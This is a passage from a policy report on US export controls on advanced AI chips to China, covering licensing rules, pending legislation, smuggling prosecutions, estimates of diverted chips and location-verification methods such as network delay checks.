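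The laboratory can confirm that a chip is as slow as its maker claims. But to check whether the buyer keeps its promises about remote users and security, BIS depends largely on documents that the buyer supplies to the exporter.

Easier review applies only to chips exported from the United States. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so to qualify they must pass through the United States on their way to China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the United States simultaneously raised tariffs on chips defined by the same performance thresholds. The tariff is 25%, so when the chips enter the country the government can collect the share Trump announced without formally taxing an export.

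The rule also treats Chinese companies better at home than abroad. A Chinese cloud company seeking H200s for use in Beijing gets case-by-case review, but its subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur faces a presumption of denial for the same chips. BIS does not explain the difference. It may want to keep the American testing and tariff in place, but the effect is odd for a policy meant to keep computing power away from China.

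### China's own limits on buying

Even when the United States licenses a chip for export, Chinese companies can buy it only if Beijing agrees. At the end of July 2025, about two weeks after the United States reopened H20 sales, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained a back door or a tracking function. Nvidia denied it. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in September they reportedly told the largest companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. Nvidia's H20 sales were about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter to April.

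The H200 got a similar reception. In mid-January 2026, news agencies reported that Chinese customs officers had orders to keep it out. By the end of the month, they reported that Beijing had approved purchases of several hundred thousand by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. China wants its chip designers, above all Huawei, to have customers, but its AI developers need more computing power than those designers can supply. Approving purchases one company at a time lets officials adjust the balance between these needs.

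*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and had told investors to expect no revenue from China. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips. The January rule therefore seems to have led to far fewer sales than its cap would allow.

### The interim final rule of November 2026

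BIS's next large change took effect on 19 November 2026. An interim final rule applies at once and takes public comments afterwards, in this case until 19 January 2027. It has four parts:

1. An end-use control requires a licence for chips bound for data centres, anywhere in the world, that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.
2. A destination control requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil.
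3. Foundries and packaging companies lose some of the ways to show that a designer's chip is not a controlled AI chip.
4. BIS formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

The rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". According to a footnote, the term comes from Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. Only the name has changed. An "advanced SI semiconductor" in this rule is an ordinary AI chip such as the H100, although in AI research "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any person.

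The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes its own rules, but *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the remote access rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS will have to interpret and enforce the rule.

### Licences for five countries

Before November, a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could in practice buy any number of Nvidia servers without a licence. The 2023 rule required licences for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which included Vietnam and most of the Middle East but none of the five countries added in November. The Bureau of Industry and Security added the five because they "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and it applied the requirement to sales within each country as well as shipments into it.

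The requirement does not apply if the company receiving the chips has its headquarters in the United States, or has an ultimate parent there, as long as the exporter reports the transaction. Some invented examples show how this works:

| Transaction | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian cloud company buys Nvidia servers from Taiwan | Yes |
| A Japanese company equips its data centre in Thailand | Yes, because the exclusion does not extend to allies |
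| Microsoft equips its own data centre in Malaysia | No, but the exporter must report it |
| A dealer in Singapore sells servers to another Singaporean company | Yes, as an in-country transfer |
| The Indonesian subsidiary of a Chinese company buys servers | Yes, as it has since 2023 |

The exclusion makes sense for enforcement because the US government can reach an American parent company's assets, staff and other licences, which gives the company a lot to lose. The exclusion also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage, because Microsoft can install new chips in Malaysia while a local competitor waits for a licence decision. An American company could still rent the chips to Chinese customers, so the exclusion's effectiveness depends on the remote-access control that accompanies it.

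Licensing is also difficult because Malaysia and Thailand assemble AI servers as well as use them. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule keeps the Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception, which the Diffusion Rule introduced for companies that develop, make or store controlled chips and computers. This exception should let a server maker in Johor keep receiving GPUs to build into its products. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect had a 30-day grace period, subject to conditions.

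### Why these five?

BIS gives little evidence for its choice. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the rule contains no country-by-country account of diversion and doesn't show how much new licences would help compared with better enforcement of existing controls. The second criticism is more serious, because a smuggler who lies about the final buyer can also lie on a licence application, though an application at least gives officials a chance to investigate before the chips leave.

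CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) describes a loophole in Southeast Asia that Chinese companies have used to access advanced chips. In estimating smuggling, Epoch AI assumed that small Asian cloud companies were among the main channels. Singapore responded that it does not condone companies using their association with it to break other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026).

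Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticises the rule for giving no reason, and suggests that the most likely one is a data centre under construction at the port of Pecém, which TikTok, founded by the Chinese company ByteDance, plans to use. If that is the reason, the country requirement fills a gap in the rest of the rule. The remote-access control exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show, such as TikTok's. Under that control alone, a Brazilian owner could have bought chips to run TikTok's recommendations without a licence. It now needs one because the data centre is in Brazil. BIS has not confirmed this explanation, and a licence requirement for a whole country is a broad measure if the concern is a single data centre.

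Listing restricted countries also gives traders a reason to move to unlisted ones, such as the Philippines. To counter this, the rule lets the Commerce Secretary add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Under the rule, governments that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions or a lower status in the export-control system. Those threats may persuade governments to police their dealers, but they give companies in every unlisted country a reason to wonder whether their country will be restricted next.

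### Affiliates of listed companies

The Entity List names companies one at a time, and a listed company can set up a new subsidiary faster than BIS can add it. BIS added Inspur, a large Chinese server maker, in March 2023 but did not add six of its subsidiaries until two years later.

The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 was meant to end this. It adds up holdings, so if one listed company owns 30% of a business and another owns 25%, the business passes the rule's 50% threshold and needs a licence for the same goods as its owners. Exporters had to find out who owned their customers, which can be very difficult when the customer is a private company with several layers of shareholders.

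The rule was in force for six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) suspended it as part of the truce over rare earths. The rule will apply again after 10 January 2027 unless BIS extends the suspension a second time.

The suspension matters less for advanced AI chips than for other goods. A subsidiary with a Chinese ultimate parent already needs a licence under the headquarters test, whether or not the parent is on the Entity List. The suspension still leaves a gap for joint ventures, where listed companies may hold half the shares without being the ultimate parent, and for the less advanced chips and equipment that the headquarters test does not cover.

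### The AI Overwatch Act and the 2027 defence bill

All the changes described so far came from the executive branch, which can undo them just as quickly. The AI Overwatch Act, which the Republican senator Jim Banks has championed, would limit that freedom. According to Faisal, it would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It also deals with Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres.

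The ban would change little at first, since BIS already reviews Blackwell exports to China under a presumption of denial. It would mainly stop the president from relaxing that policy, as he did for the H20 and the H200. The 30-day review resembles the procedure for large arms sales. Congress has never stopped an arms sale that way, because the president can veto its resolution and an override needs two-thirds of both chambers. The waiting period may matter more than the power to block a sale, because it would make the sale public before the chips leave.

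Supporters attached the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported in July that the Senate version included it. That same week, Beijing condemned the chip measures as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Williams's *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (2026) reported that the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212. The two chambers then had to negotiate a common text.

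That text, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), came out on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that it includes new powers for Congress over chip exports, a requirement for companies to track their chips, and the MATCH Act on chipmaking machines. Chris McGuire, a White House security official under President Biden, told them that the bill would ban Blackwell exports to China for 18 months and require the Commerce Department to license remote access. If Congress passes it, a later administration could not simply withdraw the licence requirement for remote access, as this one withdrew the Diffusion Rule.

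The MATCH Act survived in a weaker form. According to Faisal, the earlier draft banned ASML and other toolmakers from servicing restricted machines in China, while the current version would require them to get US permission. McGuire said the act would still stop the use of American technology in several important tools that companies can now sell in China.

As of 8 December the bill was not law. The House could vote on it that week, and it would then need the Senate's approval and the president's signature. Chip companies have won late changes before, as in 2025, when Nvidia lobbied successfully, with White House support, to remove the Gain AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. This time the measures were already in the negotiated text. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose consent they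 needed, had agreed to them on 3 December.

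## How controlled chips are smuggled and how cases are caught

An official who reviews a licence application can judge only the buyer named on it, and until November 2026 a sale to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand usually needed no application. Smugglers have exploited both weaknesses. A real company in a permitted country orders the chips openly, and someone then sends them on to China, so smugglers seldom have to sneak chips past American customs officers.

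### Four stages and the records they leave

Most known smuggling cases follow the same pattern. Every stage creates records, but different companies and governments hold them, so nobody sees the whole route.

| Stage | What happens | Records | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sale | A server maker or distributor sells to a company in a permitted country | Order, payment, serial numbers, export filing | The seller, BIS |
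| Intermediary | A trading or cloud company takes delivery for someone else | Company register, bank transfers, warehouse lease | Banks, local police |
| False end user | The intermediary declares that it will use the servers itself | End-user statement, data-centre and power contracts | The seller's auditors, BIS inspectors |
| Onward shipment | A freight company takes the servers to China | Customs declarations, waybills, trade statistics | Customs services |

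The first sale can look legitimate. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a Los Angeles case in which the shipping papers listed Malaysia or Singapore as the destination, and prosecutors accept that exports to either country didn't need a licence at the time.

A seller has a better chance of exposing a false end user, because AI servers need a large building and a lot of electricity. The biggest American case concerns $2.5 billion of servers, which Epoch AI estimates held about 80,000 chips, half of them Nvidia B200s. Those chips would draw roughly 70 megawatts, before cooling. Prosecutors allege that the buyer had nowhere to store or run most of the servers. Anyone who compared the buyer's orders with its power contracts should have noticed the mismatch.

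### How many chips reach China

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers extrapolate from known cases. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. The paper models two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries. In the other, cloud companies set up as fronts buy in bulk from server makers and pass on part of the order. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considers this data unreliable.

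Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 blends two calculations:

- **Chips leaving lawful channels.** Indictments and press investigations allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces this total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, then scales it up for cases nobody has detected. The median is 530,000.
- **Chips on sale in China.** Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the volume each one handles, and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own supply. The median is 700,000.

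The first calculation depends most on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's median estimate of that share is 25%, with a 90% range of 10–80%, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, a 25% detection rate would imply a total of 600,000. A rate of 80% would imply fewer than 190,000, and a rate of 10% would imply 1.5 million.

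About 90% of the alleged total comes from two cases, the server maker Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. The Megaspeed figure is the difference between the number of GPUs the company imported, which press investigators put at 136,000 or more, and the equivalent of about 86,000 that Nvidia had catalogued at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China or been somewhere else, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none were smuggled.

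Epoch AI's report also sets out yearly figures from CNAS and from Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk:

| Year | Estimate by | Chips (median) | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 |
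| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000–1,289,000 |

The computing power of smuggled chips grew faster than their number because smugglers moved on to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI also took its numbers of dealers for that year from CNAS. All the estimates stop at the end of 2025.

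These amounts are large compared with lawful supply. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports or domestic production. Smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's AI compute at the median estimate, and more than half at the top of the range. China's legal purchases of the H20 before the April 2025 ban cost almost $18 billion but came to only about 220,000 H100-equivalents. For 2024 alone, CNAS estimates a lower share, with smuggling providing 10% of the training capacity that China acquired that year and a range of 1–40%.

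Researchers can also look for signs of smuggling in customs data. In September 2026 Epoch AI found that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would explain the gap, since a Chinese importer breaks no Chinese law by declaring a chip that left Malaysia under a false description. But lawful trade can also produce gaps, because importing countries usually record where goods were made and exporting countries where they are going. China could record a server built in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong as an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia records it as an export to Hong Kong.

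Individual shipments are much harder to find. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, well under 1% of the gap in the Malaysian figures. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, so its total is a minimum. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips as part of larger contracts between July 2025 and January 2026.

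### The Super Micro prosecution

On 19 March 2026 US prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Super Micro, Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, an outside broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the men had a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", order servers and claim to be their end user. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, just after the United States banned sales of the H20.

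The defendants allegedly hid the missing servers by filling warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas. EconoTimes reports that Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers at the buyer's premises in August 2025, but prosecutors say the real ones were already gone. They also allege that Sun helped move serial-number labels onto replicas in December, before an inspection by the US Commerce Department, and security cameras filmed the work.

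Sun signed a plea agreement on 12 November. He pleaded guilty to four counts, must give prosecutors information if they ask, and is due to be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large. Sun's plea makes it much harder to argue that there was no scheme, but it does not prove what Liaw knew. Super Micro is not a defendant and told Reuters that it had cooperated with investigators.

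A new indictment on 8 December added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman whom prosecutors describe as a fugitive, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). They allege that he paid for servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers and arranged their shipment to China. The department also says he owns a company that develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports that Shao, Liaw and Chang each face three conspiracy counts.

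### Megaspeed and Nvidia's response

US prosecutors apparently first tied Megaspeed to smuggling publicly in the December indictment, but the company is not a defendant. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024, according to the *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026). In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for its sales records. In June, Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed together. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. House Democrats have asked whether anyone halted the inquiry and whether Nvidia contacted investigators, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Those questions remain open, and the two departments have not accused Nvidia of anything.

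Megaspeed says its business is "legitimate and lawful". Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that its former chief executive, Alice Huang, had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). They warned her for giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company, and Singapore has barred her from returning. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Malaysia is examining whether hardware imported by a Megaspeed subsidiary later left the country. Megaspeed has announced an audit of its inventory.

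Nvidia's account of chip smuggling has changed. The company earlier claimed that "there is no evidence of chip diversion", as Tom's Hardware noted. After the March charges, it said that strict compliance was a priority and that it was working with customers and the government, according to Choudhury (2026), in *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*. In December its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that diversion was hard to control because it probably came from a "customer's customer's customer". The charges do not accuse Huang or Nvidia of direct involvement, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*.

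Huang's explanation fits the Super Micro case, in which Nvidia sold chips to a server maker that sold servers to an intermediary. It fits the Megaspeed case less well, because press reports cited by Epoch AI name Nvidia as a direct supplier. US officials have reportedly pointed to gaps in Nvidia's checks on its buyers (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*). At the end of November, Nvidia announced a new compliance post that reports to the chief executive and the board.

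### Cases in Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere

Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so its prosecutors charge people with deceiving the supplier. They charged the first three men in February 2025. By July 2026 they had also charged a fourth person and four companies, and police had seized or frozen more than S$56 million in assets, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026).

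On 13 November, Singapore charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, with 41 counts, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports. Police allege that two companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, obtained 917 servers from a third, Aperia International, in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. If each server held eight chips, the 917 servers held about 7,300. The charges concern false statements made to buy the servers and do not establish that the servers reached China. The wider investigation has led to charges against five people and six companies, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026). Chua's *Nvidia chips case* (2026) reports that early findings in that investigation showed Dell and Super Micro servers going from Singapore to Malaysia.

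Malaysian customs officers found 30 servers in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's airport on 15 October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that they were being shipped between two Asian countries, which the officers did not name. At about $400,000 each, they were probably complete eight-chip servers. Officials suspect a syndicate and have seized $25 million worth of chips in linked cases.

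Thailand came under suspicion months before BIS added it to the licensing list. NTD's *Chinese National and 2 US Citizens Charged* (2026) reports that US prosecutors charged three people on 25 March 2026 with trying to send AI chips to China through Thailand. In May, US authorities flagged a company in Bangkok. In August, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port of Keelung indicted nine people, alleging that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia B300 chips had entered China. More recently, US authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company accused of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

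By mid-November, US prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations since January 2025. Some of the smaller cases have progressed furthest. The Texas company Hao Global, for example, admitted in a plea deal to dealings in 1,776 H100-equivalents that investigators believe reached China. But a judge in one US case has excluded key evidence, so not every prosecution will succeed.

### What inspectors can and cannot find

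The Commerce Department says it spotted Megaspeed through its own monitoring, and Malaysian officers found the 30 servers in a customs check. Singapore's home affairs minister said in 2025 that an anonymous tip had started the first investigation there. Journalists found dealers in China and compared import records with what was in Megaspeed's data centres.

Company audits have a weaker record. Super Micro's auditors counted thousands of servers without discovering that they were fakes. Counting boxes and reading labels doesn't show whether the servers are real, so an inspector has to switch on a sample of them or use the location checks that some chips now support.

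BIS also has few people to send. As of 2023, a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. CNAS put the bureau's total budget at $191 million in 2025, of which about $55 million was for enforcement. Company-1 alone bought servers worth 45 times that amount. The White House asked Congress for $313 million for 2026. More staff would help, but BIS agents have no police powers abroad and need the host government's cooperation, as they had in Singapore. Inside China they need the consent of the Ministry of Commerce, so inspections have to happen before the chips arrive there.

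Cooperation has to work in both directions. Singapore asked for information about Super Micro in 2025 and has received little (Koh, 2026, *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police*). To prove that a buyer deceived an American supplier, Singaporean police need the supplier's records from the United States. American prosecutors need witnesses, bank records and access to warehouses in Asia.

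The Commerce and Justice departments say penalties in export cases have risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration. They give no totals, and the figure covers every kind of export, so it is weak evidence about AI chip cases.

CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes controlling the first sale more tightly through certified distributors, approved freight companies and digital waybills that are harder to forge. These measures would make false paperwork riskier. They would be less effective against a buyer like Company-1, which allegedly took delivery normally and then sent the servers on, unless approved carriers also had to handle every later shipment.

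### Paying people to report smuggling

A large diversion scheme involves brokers, warehouse workers, drivers and bookkeepers. The people who unpack fake servers can tell they are fake, even if an auditor can't. CNAS therefore proposes paying whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does. The SEC gives them 10–30% of the penalties that result from their reports. It has paid out more than $2.2 billion since 2011, which implies penalties of at least $7 billion. Senators from both parties introduced a bill for a similar export-control programme in April 2025.

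The maximum fine is twice the value of the transactions, which would be about $1 billion for the $510 million of servers in the Super Micro case. A whistleblower's share of that would be $100–300 million, probably far more than most participants earn from smuggling. A reward might bring in information before the servers leave, whereas prosecutors got Sun's cooperation only after his arrest.

But the government can pay informants a share of a fine only if it collects the fine. A shell company in Malaysia may have no assets that an American court can reach, so rewards would work best against manufacturers, distributors and freight companies with business in the United States. Informants in Asia may also fear prosecution or retaliation at home, which American law can do little to prevent. BIS would need extra staff to read the tips before the first fines came in, even if CNAS is right that the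 programme would eventually pay for itself. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, more than half of them from two people.

CNAS also suggests letting private individuals sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty, as they already can in cases of fraud against the government. Such lawsuits could proceed when BIS is too busy to act. But they could alert suspects or expose intelligence sources, so Congress would need to let the Justice Department keep a case secret or stop it. Rewards for tips carry less of that risk, because BIS would still decide when to act on them.

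## Tracking chips after they are sold

Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. Super Micro's auditors had a similar problem when they allegedly mistook replicas for real servers. Engineers and lawmakers have proposed several ways to track chips after they are sold, and the US defence bill would make some form of tracking compulsory.

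### Five ways to keep track

| Method | What it establishes | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's declaration | That the owner has made a statement and can face punishment if it is false | Paperwork | Owners willing to lie |
| Chip registry | Who should have each chip, and where | A database, and a report of every sale and move | Sales and moves that nobody reports |
| On-site inventory | That hardware is there on the day of the visit | Inspectors' time and travel | Good replicas, and anything that happens between visits |
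| Tracker in a shipment | The route one crate took | A small device, and staff to follow it | Other crates, and the servers once someone unpacks them |
| Network delay check | That a particular chip is within a certain distance of a server | Software and servers | Chips that are offline, and who is using the chip |

A registry lists each chip's identity number, owner and declared site. If one had existed, Megaspeed would have had to name a site for the GPUs missing from Nvidia's catalogue, and officials could have inspected it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds a registry in seven. A registry is easiest to start at the factory, because few companies make and package advanced chips. For chips already in use, it would have to start with what their owners declared.

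An inventory is harder to cheat, provided the owner does not know when the inspector is coming. The Super Micro defendants allegedly had time to relabel replicas before an inspection. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that nuclear inspections avoid this problem by being random or at very short notice.

Location trackers are most useful for investigations. US authorities reportedly hid some in suspect shipments of AI servers in 2025. A tracker costs almost nothing compared with a $400,000 server, and until a smuggler finds it, it can lead investigators to the warehouses and freight companies along the route.

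In September 2026, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published *Tracking AI Chips*, which judges tracking methods by how accurate and secure the results are and whether regulators can verify and repeat them. It rates network delay checks, often called pings, and physical inspections above other location technologies, inventory software, and inspections by video or post. Pings are cheaper than inspections and scale better, so CSET would use them to produce leads and send inspectors to follow up.

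Machines in the same data centre can also confirm each other's presence. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems that constantly exchange messages, so a thief would have to move all of them to avoid detection. This could reveal the theft of a few servers from a working site. But a smuggler who moved thousands of servers together could go undetected unless at least one machine also had to prove its location to an outsider.

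### How a delay check works

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed using network delay to check the location of AI chips. The procedure has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge containing a random number.
2. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key held in its hardware and returns the result. No other device should have that key, so the signature identifies the chip. The random number changes every time, so a recording of an old reply would fail.
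3. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the round trip took.
4. The operator of the landmark converts that time into a maximum distance.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so for a round trip of *t* milliseconds:

**maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × t**

For a landmark in Singapore, straight-line distances give these minimum times:

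| Place | Distance from Singapore (km) | Shortest possible round trip (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Johor Bahru, Malaysia | 20 | 0.2 |
| Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia | 310 | 3.1 |
| Penang, Malaysia | 590 | 5.9 |
| Bangkok, Thailand | 1,420 | 14.2 |
| Sanya, China | 1,980 | 19.8 |
| Shenzhen, China | 2,600 | 26 |

If a chip sends a valid reply in 5 milliseconds, it must be within 500 kilometres of the server it is replying to, so it could be in Johor or Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen. Radio and laser links through air can be up to 50% faster than fibre, so a cautious regulator might allow 150 kilometres per millisecond instead of 100. That would raise the limit to 750 kilometres, still less than a third of the distance to Shenzhen.

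Replies take longer than the minimum because cables do not run in straight lines, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to sign. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the limit. If a chip in Kuala Lumpur took 10 milliseconds to reply instead of 3, the reply would show only that the chip was within 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. That area includes parts of Indonesia and southern Thailand but extends only about halfway to Sanya, the nearest large Chinese city.

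The method is much better at ruling out a distant country than at identifying the right one. A 5-millisecond reply fits Singapore, southern Malaysia and part of Sumatra equally well. Sending servers on from Singapore to Johor can now require a licence, but a landmark in Singapore would probably not detect the move, because it might add only a fifth of a millisecond to the reply time. Ordinary variations in network traffic would hide a difference that small.

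GPS is more precise than delay checks, but its signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls, and a smuggler can imitate them fairly easily. IAPS concludes that delay checks are harder to fake and precise enough for export controls.

### Slow replies, stolen keys and silence

A slow reply proves little about where a chip is. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip is somewhere within 4,000 kilometres of the landmark, which could mean Kuala Lumpur or Shenzhen. The chip may have moved to China, or the line may be congested. An owner can also delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot speed up the signal to make it seem closer. A regulator can therefore use a fast reply to rule out places, but should follow up a slow one by trying another landmark or sending an inspector.

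With too few landmarks, many honest owners would get slow results. The problem is worst near borders. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from China, so a landmark there could rule out a chip being in China only if the chip replied in under 1.4 milliseconds. A chip elsewhere in northern Vietnam would need another landmark nearby.

Stolen keys are a more serious weakness. Anyone who extracted the key from a chip in Shenzhen could put it on a computer in Johor and answer from there on the chip's behalf. A relay in Johor without the key would not work, because each challenge would still have to go to Shenzhen and back. Smugglers could also tamper with the chip or its firmware, the built-in software that controls it. A flaw in one chip model could defeat the check for every chip of that model.

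Ansari argues that governance hardware only needs to be tamper-evident, meaning that an inspector can find traces of interference, rather than tamper-proof. This standard is sensible for location checks on commercial smugglers, because a doctored chip would give prosecutors evidence of intent, which false paperwork often doesn't. It offers less protection once the chips are in China, where BIS cannot inspect them without the government's consent.

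The easiest way to avoid a delay check is to disconnect the chip from the outside network, where it can't reply but can still do useful work. Regulators would need a registry to tell which unresponsive chips are missing and who last had them, so IAPS recommends combining a registry with delay checks. CSET would also make a single body responsible for knowing where each chip belongs, even after several sales. Otherwise, each owner could blame the next. The responsible body could be BIS, the chip's designer or a trusted third party.

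Even so, delay checks might have exposed the alleged Super Micro scheme sooner. A non-working replica has no key and cannot sign a challenge. Prosecutors say many of the real servers left for China about three months before the auditors counted the replicas. If the buyer had been required to connect its servers and keep them connected, thousands of missing replies would have been hard to explain. This warning would still have come after the servers left, but perhaps in time to stop the next shipment.

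### The H100 demonstration and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Recent Nvidia GPUs can already prove their identity with a cryptographic signature, and companies use this feature commercially. Transformer's 2025 article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that researchers had demonstrated delay-based location checks on H100s. Their landmark servers ran on Google Cloud Run, which anyone can rent. The demonstration showed that the method works on a widely used chip with ordinary servers, but not how well it would work against an owner who was trying to cheat.

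Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, began as optional software for monitoring GPUs. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) says Nvidia announced it in December 2025 so customers could track their chips' performance across several data centres, and that the data could indicate which country a chip was in. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia described it as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. The company said it would require neoclouds (specialist companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool.

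Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs at that point, which shows that Nvidia can run such a system on many working chips. But if all of them were B200s, each worth about 2.3 H100s by TPP, they would still make up just over 1% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that designers had sold by the end of 2025.

Nvidia's requirement should help with small Asian cloud companies like Megaspeed. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool is free, so neoclouds have no reason to refuse it over cost. But the requirement as announced does not cover trading companies that buy servers from a distributor and never run them. Nvidia says it will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

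Nvidia and its customers would both have a conflict of interest if they ran the checks. Nvidia would lose a customer by reporting a failed check, and the customer might lose its supply of chips. CSET therefore recommends that a third party certified by BIS operate the landmarks and the servers that collect the results.

### What a network of landmarks would cost

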